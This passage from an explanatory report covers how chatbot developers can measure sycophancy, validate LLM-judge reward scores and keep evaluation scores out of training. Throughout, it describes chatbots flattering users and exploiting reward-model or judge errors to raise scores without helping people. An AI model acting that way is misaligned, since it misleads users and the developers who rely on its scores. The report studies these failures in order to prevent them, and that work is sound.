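Asking users a week later how they feel would give less credit for relief that fades by the evening. The persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best evidence that real outcomes can work as a reward, but its reward model learned from opinions measured straight after each conversation. The study therefore doesn't show whether delayed reports would work as well.

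Delayed reports are noisy because many other things affect a person's well-being over a week. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being between users of two versions of a chatbot takes about 6,300 people per version. The reports also don't show which reply helped. To train at a practical speed, a developer would probably build a reward model to predict the reports, and the chatbot could then exploit that model's errors.

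The people who answer may also be unrepresentative of users as a whole. Suppose that 500 users feel better and mostly delete the app, while another 500 come to rely on it. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second answer a survey in the app, 86% of the answers come from people who rely on it. Emailing the survey to a random sample of users and paying them to answer would reduce this bias.

Delay doesn't remove sycophancy either. A woman whose chatbot blamed her brother for their quarrel may still be pleased with the advice a month later. Asking whether she and her brother have spoken since would be more informative than asking how much she liked the conversation.

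### Keeping a score out of training

Developers can keep one tone score out of the reward and use it only for evaluation, so that the chatbot can't learn directly from it. The score can still become less reliable if they use it to choose between versions of the chatbot. The best of ten versions will score about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and with a score like the one in the worked example, only a quarter of that gain would be real. Repeatedly editing the training data until the score improves has a similar effect.

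The evaluation score also needs different faults from the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained models with a reward model trained on the same human preferences and with a language model not trained on them. Evaluation with the language model revealed more cases in which further training made the replies worse. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' CARE model gained far more on one benchmark when a model related to its training judge graded it than when GPT-5.5 did. A developer who keeps a score for evaluation should therefore use it rarely, change the test conversations and regularly compare it with new human ratings.

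### Whether every added measure becomes a target

Using several measures can make the scores harder to exploit if the measures make different mistakes, although each new one may also give the model something else to exploit. Suppose three checks each let through 20% of bad replies. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of bad replies pass all three, but if they make the same mistakes, 20% do.

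The reply is convincing when the checks work in different ways, such as comparing a claim with a known answer, searching a log for a reminder the chatbot promised to set, and asking the user a week later. It is much weaker for a panel of LLM judges. The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Even with three independent checks, about eight in 1,000 bad drafts would pass all three, and training would make drafts like them more common. Extra checks also reject more good replies. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them, three independent checks together reject 27%. Adding checks is still worthwhile because it makes exploits rarer and delays their discovery during training, but at least one check has to stay out of the reward to detect exploits once training has found them.

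### What developers promise and what they measure

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later promised to let behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability block a launch. It also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and admitted that its research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of its release checks. These are policy statements from May 2025, and the post gives no figures for how sycophantic the model was before or after the update.

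On emotional reliance, OpenAI does have measured results, from its four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

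These figures depend on the classifier, which is itself an automated scorer. If it caught 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a reported 9% would mean a true rate of about 5%, and a reported 25% would mean about 27%. The rates would still differ between subjects despite such errors, unless the classifier wrongly flagged conversations more often on some subjects than on others. The figures don't measure how often Claude manipulates people or whether people come to depend on it.

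### A validation plan for a supportiveness score

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on an LLM judge's 1-to-10 score for supportiveness. It first has to define what the score should measure. It might decide that a reply is supportive if, a week later, the person feels understood and better able to deal with the problem. The score would then measure an effect on the person, so neither kind wording nor the chatbot's inner state would be enough. If staff can't agree on what evidence would show that a score was wrong, the company should not go on to the next step. The cut-offs in the following steps are illustrative, and the company should set its own before it sees any results.

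Next, three experts compare 300 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair come from the same model and answer the same message, because a judge that ranks models well may still rank replies poorly. Suppose the experts agree with one another on 75% of the pairs and the judge agrees with them on 71%, give or take 5 points. That is good enough to continue, but if the judge agreed with them on only 60%, the score would be ruled out.

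The company then changes the tone of replies while keeping the help they offer the same, and changes the help while keeping the tone. For the person whose father died on Tuesday, the judge might give these scores:

| | Offers to write a message to his friends | Offers no help |
|---|---|---|
| Warm wording | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Plain wording | 5.2 | 4.7 |

Warm wording adds 3.2 points to the score, while the offer of help adds only 0.5. That difference would rule out training on the score, because the chatbot would mostly learn to sound warm. The company should also write pairs of equally warm replies to people with false beliefs, with one reply agreeing and the other correcting them. If the judge usually scores the agreeing reply higher, the company should not train on the score.

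Shi and colleagues have shown that the half of this step that concerns tone is practical. They used GPT-4o to write empathetic and unempathetic replies that contained similar facts, and added comparisons with short neutral replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choice of the more empathetic reply matched people's choice 80% of the time.

To test the score against later reports, the company recruits 800 people who want support with a real problem. For a random half of them, the system writes 12 drafts at each turn and sends the one with the highest score. The others get a draft picked at random. If high-scoring replies improve people's reports a week later by 0.2 standard deviations, a study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the company finds no benefit, it has no good reason to train on the score.

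If the score passes, the company trains a model on it briefly and saves several versions along the way. New people who want support talk to each version and rate how much it helped. If the judge's score rises from 6.0 to 7.2 and then 8.5, while people's ratings go from 6.0 to 6.6 and then back to 6.1, the company should stop at the middle version. If people's ratings never rise, the company should reject the score. The company also needs a control model, trained on the same conversations without the tone reward, to tell whether any loss of accuracy comes from the reward or from the conversations.

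Finally, the company repeats every check on the trained model's replies. The judge's agreement with experts may fall even if the score is still good, because the trained model's replies are probably more alike and harder to rank. The experts' agreement with one another shows how much of the fall this explains. If they still agree on 72% of pairs but the judge's agreement with them has dropped from 71% to 58%, training has produced replies that the judge can't assess reliably. The company also randomly assigns new people to the original or the trained model. If the trained model gets higher scores but its users are no better off a week later than the original model's users, the score is unfit for training, even if it passed every earlier check.
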